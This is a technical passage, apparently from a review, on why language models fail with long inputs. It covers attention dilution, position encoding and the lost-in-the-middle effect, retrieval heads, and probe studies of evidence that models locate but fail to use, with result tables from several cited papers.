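Because the weights always add up to 1, each additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores $\Delta$ above $n$ irrelevant ones, which all have the same score. Its weight is

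$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With $\Delta = 8$, the weight is about 0.75 among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 0.03 among 100,000. The relevant token still has by far the highest score, but 97 percent of the average now comes from the rest. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the gap needed to keep a given weight:

$$\Delta = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1 - w}$$

For a relevant token to keep a fixed attention weight, the gap between its score and the irrelevant tokens' scores must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, $n$. A weight of 0.75 requires a gap of 8.0 among 1,000 tokens and 12.6 among 100,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement when the irrelevant scores vary at random.

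This sketch leaves out a lot. An 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand heads, later layers can amplify a weak signal, and training can teach a head to produce larger gaps. Irrelevant tokens also vary in score, and a distractor token that scores 7 above the others gets as much weight as about 1,100 of them. This would help explain why related passages do more harm than unrelated text of the same length. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the outcome depends on the few closest competitors rather than on the overall spread of scores.

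One proposed fix is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the input length $n$, which widens the gaps between them. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the right factor in a simplified model is of order $\log n$. A smaller factor makes the tokens' representations nearly identical, while a larger one makes each token attend almost only to itself. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top, and can range from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that no single factor suits every head and adjusts each head separately.

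Training can also change how a model distributes its attention. Attention heads often put much of their weight on the first few tokens, regardless of their content, which leaves less for the evidence. On one sample of 4,096 tokens, a model put 13.5 percent of its attention on the content of the context after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 41.4 percent after training with the method in *FocuSFT* (2026).

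### Dilution in collections of up to 10,000 documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that best answers a query. Each training input held 256 documents, and the test collections held 500 to 10,000 documents, or up to about a million tokens.

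The table shows results on web search queries. The second column gives the size of the gold document's contribution relative to the whole attention output of layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of its answer. The last column gives results for a conventional retriever built from the same base model.

| Documents | Gold document's share of attention output | At least one head in layer 19 ranks it first (%) | Model outputs its code (%) | Conventional retriever (%) |
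|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | – | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

(The paper's results table lists almost 100 percent for the head measure at every size, which contradicts its text.)

With 5,000 documents, at least one of 16 attention heads ranked the gold document first for a third of the queries, while the model output that document's code for less than a fifth. The first figure is a generous measure of what the heads found, because a query counts if any one of them ranked the gold document first.

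Dilution can't explain the whole decline. The conventional retriever scores each document separately, so extra documents can't take attention away from the right one, yet its accuracy also fell by 75 points. The task got harder as the collections grew, because the smaller ones left out most of the wrong documents that closely resemble each query's answer. Only the gap between the last two columns needs another explanation, and part of it may come from testing the small model on collections up to 40 times as large as those it was trained on. Gollapudi and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent. This drop is close to the retriever's, so it is weak evidence of dilution in a commercial model.

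Their attempts to repair the model are better evidence. At 10,000 documents, restricting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores raised accuracy from 0.2 to 18.8 percent. Scaling the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents raised it to about 17 percent. Even then, the gold document received only 1.9 percent of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.18 percent, so a small share can be enough for a correct answer.

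Dilution also doesn't explain the losses that Du, Tian and colleagues found with masked filler, which added only distance.

### Distance, position and training data

Attention scores don't reflect word order unless the model adds information about position. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each token's vectors by angles proportional to the token's position before an attention head compares them. The score for two tokens then depends partly on the distance between them.

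Language models are trained on few pairs of tokens that are far apart. In a text of $L$ tokens, only $L - i$ pairs are $i$ positions apart, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair 2,047 positions apart. Many training texts are also short. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in SlimPajama, a public training collection, fewer than 5 percent of pairs were at least 1,536 positions apart when the training length was 2,048.

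They then trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and one on up to 4,096. At regular intervals they measured the effective length, the longest input in which the model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion to reach the same length. But both reached 1,280 tokens once their training had included that distance between tokens about 100 billion times. With only two small models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

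The same researchers' proposed remedy, STRING, gives stronger evidence. When the model runs, STRING replaces rarely trained distances between tokens with shorter ones that were common in training. In a nine-token example, the distances from the last token change from 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, followed by a small correction so that distant tokens aren't treated as close ones. Without retraining, this raised the scores of seven open-weight models on the hidden-number test by 18 points on average. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than 10 points on broader long-context benchmarks. The text and the weights stayed the same, so the rarely trained distances had evidently been lowering the models' scores.

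If distance from the question is the problem, a model should fail most often on evidence at the start of a very long input. An and colleagues found that most failures of 13 open-weight models involved evidence in the first third of the document. Veseli and colleagues' finding that the start of the input loses its advantage as the context window fills up also fits the distance explanation.

The dip in the middle of shorter inputs needs a different explanation. A token can attend only to tokens before it, so the first tokens influence all later ones, which then pass that influence on. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this restriction favours the start of the input more strongly with every layer, while rotary encoding favours recent tokens. In their experiments with very small networks, accuracy dipped for answers in the middle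 only when the training examples put the answer first or last.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues instead that a U-shape exists before any training and without position encoding. Chowdhury attributes it to one-way attention combined with residual connections, which carry each token's own information from one layer to the next. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add position encoding to these components and also get profiles that are often U-shaped.

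Both analyses describe how much influence each position has, not how accurately the model answers. The architecture may well give a model its initial bias, but training can reduce it. Ma and colleagues raised accuracy by 14 points when the gold passage was in the middle, without changing the architecture.

### Heads that copy from the text

Some attention heads specialise in finding information in the input. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question about it. As the model wrote its answer, they checked which input token each head attended to most. If that token was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was writing, they counted the head as having copied it. A head's score is the share of the sentence's tokens that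 it copied, averaged over about 600 tests per model.

In every model tested, only 3 to 6 percent of attention heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Versions of a model with a longer context window or chat training mostly kept the same retrieval heads as the original. Extending the context window therefore seems to rely on a retrieval ability the model already had.

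Disabling retrieval heads shows that models rely on them. Switching off the top 50, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50 percent, while switching off random heads did much less harm. With some retrieval heads off, a model might recall only part of the hidden sentence, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more off, it invented an answer. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads in Mistral 7B lowered F1 by up to 23.1 percent, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. On three other benchmarks, disabling either type of head had little effect when the model answered directly, presumably because it was using knowledge from training.

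In *CAFE*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B's dependence on whole documents by blocking its attention from the question to chosen documents. They used two-document questions from HotpotQA, with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Attention blocked from the question to | Answers containing the reference (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5 |
| Two irrelevant documents | 59.5 |
| First gold document | 48.0 |
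| Second gold document | 42.0 |
| Both gold documents | 29.5 |
| No documents supplied | 23.0 |

Blocking both gold documents removed most of the benefit of having documents. The remaining 6.5-point advantage over no documents could be chance, because the scores come in half-point steps, which suggests 200 questions and a sampling error of about 7 points. The advantage could also come from copies of the same fact elsewhere in the input, which *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) identifies as a problem for masking tests.

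CAFE is also a method for answering questions. It uses a set of practice questions to find the heads that attend most to gold documents. For a new question, it keeps the documents those heads attend to most and moves the most promising ones to the end of the input. A second set of heads then picks likely gold documents from the remaining documents, and CAFE increases the model's attention to them. The table shows results for HotpotQA with inputs of 32,000 tokens, scored in the same way.

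| Model | All documents | Ordinary retrieval | Fine-tuned model | CAFE | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 48.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 73.0 |

For Llama, whose closed-book score was 23.0, CAFE raised the recovered share from 0.57 to 0.85. Most of the gain came from removing and reordering documents, which added 12 to 14 points. Increasing attention to the likely gold documents added another 1.5 to 5 points. CAFE therefore works mainly as a better retriever and provides little evidence that a model can learn to read the full input better.

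Llama's attention heads were better at picking out relevant documents than Llama was when prompted to name them. In the 32,000-token inputs, Peng and colleagues found 77 percent of the relevant documents by selecting them by attention, compared with 38 percent by prompting.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MuDAF*, trained such heads instead of just using them. They first looked for heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to gold passages in multi-document questions, and found that some differed from the heads that copy hidden sentences. Disabling the multi-document heads also lowered accuracy on these questions more than disabling the copying heads did. They then trained eight of the multi-document heads to match the question more closely to the gold passage and less closely to the other passages. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

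| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 50.5 | 28.9 | 37.8 |
| Same, also training eight weak heads | 62.5 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Same, also training eight strong heads (MuDAF) | 69.6 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 44.0 | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 52.0 |

MuDAF's gain of 12.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning looks less impressive because the standard Instruct version, without this training, also beat the ordinary fine-tuned model by 5 points. The HotpotQA result is also partly circular, since the researchers chose the attention heads using the same questions. MuDAF's gains are still large on the other two multi-document datasets, which are fairer tests.

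Choosing strong heads mattered, but training heads that originally put almost no attention on the gold passages also helped. Training more than eight heads added little. The method also changed other heads in the same layers, and its developers acknowledge that they can't easily trace a better answer to any one head.

### When the evidence is located but the answer is wrong

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as which document holds the answer, from a model's internal state. If it succeeds on new questions, the state contains that information. High attention to a passage shows that information from it is reaching a later token. But researchers can only show that the answer depended on the information by intervening, for example by blocking attention or altering the state, and checking whether the answer changes.

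*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used probes to predict the position of the gold document among 30 from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the best layer's probe was right more often than the model's answer, wherever the gold document was. So in some cases the location could be read from the model's state even though its answer was wrong. For example, if a probe were right on 90 percent of questions and the model on 60 percent, then on at least 30 percent of all questions the probe would be right and the model wrong.

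Probes usually located a document at a later layer when it was in the middle of the input. Answer accuracy was also lower for positions that the probes located later, possibly because the model had too few layers left to use the evidence. This is only a correlation, and some documents may be harder both to find and to use. Lu and colleagues point out that locating an answer isn't the same as extracting it.

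Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, tested whether pointing out the evidence a model has already located improves its answer. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the deeper layers attended much more to evidence sentences than to others, even when the answer was wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that read text as images. SelfElicit puts markers around the sentences with the highest attention and asks the question again. On HotpotQA, this raised exact match from 58.9 to 68.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.8 to 75.9 percent for the 70B version. Marking the entire text as important gave only 60.7 and 71.3 percent.

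The models had therefore been underusing sentences that their attention had already picked out. But the markers may do more than draw attention to the evidence. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) notes that telling a model which two of 18 documents matter also narrows its search, which may make it easier to combine the facts.

Probes can also detect whether the documents are good enough to answer from. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) took 2,391 questions, replaced the real names with invented ones, and gave each question three sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, one did not, and one contained two contradictory answers. Across 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters, a probe identified the type of set 69 to 91 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33 percent, and a classifier that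 used only word frequencies scored 36 percent, so the signal doesn't come from obvious differences in wording.

Most of the models did little better than chance when prompted to answer, decline or report a conflict as appropriate. For Qwen3.5-27B, the probe was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the best prompt. But gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test, reached 82 percent with either method. For that model, at least, the answers also reflected the information in its internal state.

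Huq and colleagues repeated the test with more documents on two models, training a new probe for each number of documents. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Model | 5 documents | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 71.7 |

All these figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 240. If that is the sample size, the sampling error is 4 to 6 points. Chance could explain Qwen's small decline, but probably not Llama's loss of 12 points. At least in Llama, extra documents seem to make the signal harder to read, so the model's failure to use it can't be the only problem. A probe trained only on five-document inputs did even worse, falling to 67.5 percent for Llama with 20 documents.

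Huq and colleagues tested whether the signal affects what a model writes by copying the internal state from one example into another of a different type. This usually changed the probe's later predictions, which shows only that the copied information persisted through the remaining layers. It also substantially changed the wording of 63 to 83 percent of the responses. They conclude that the signal influences the text but doesn't fully explain it.
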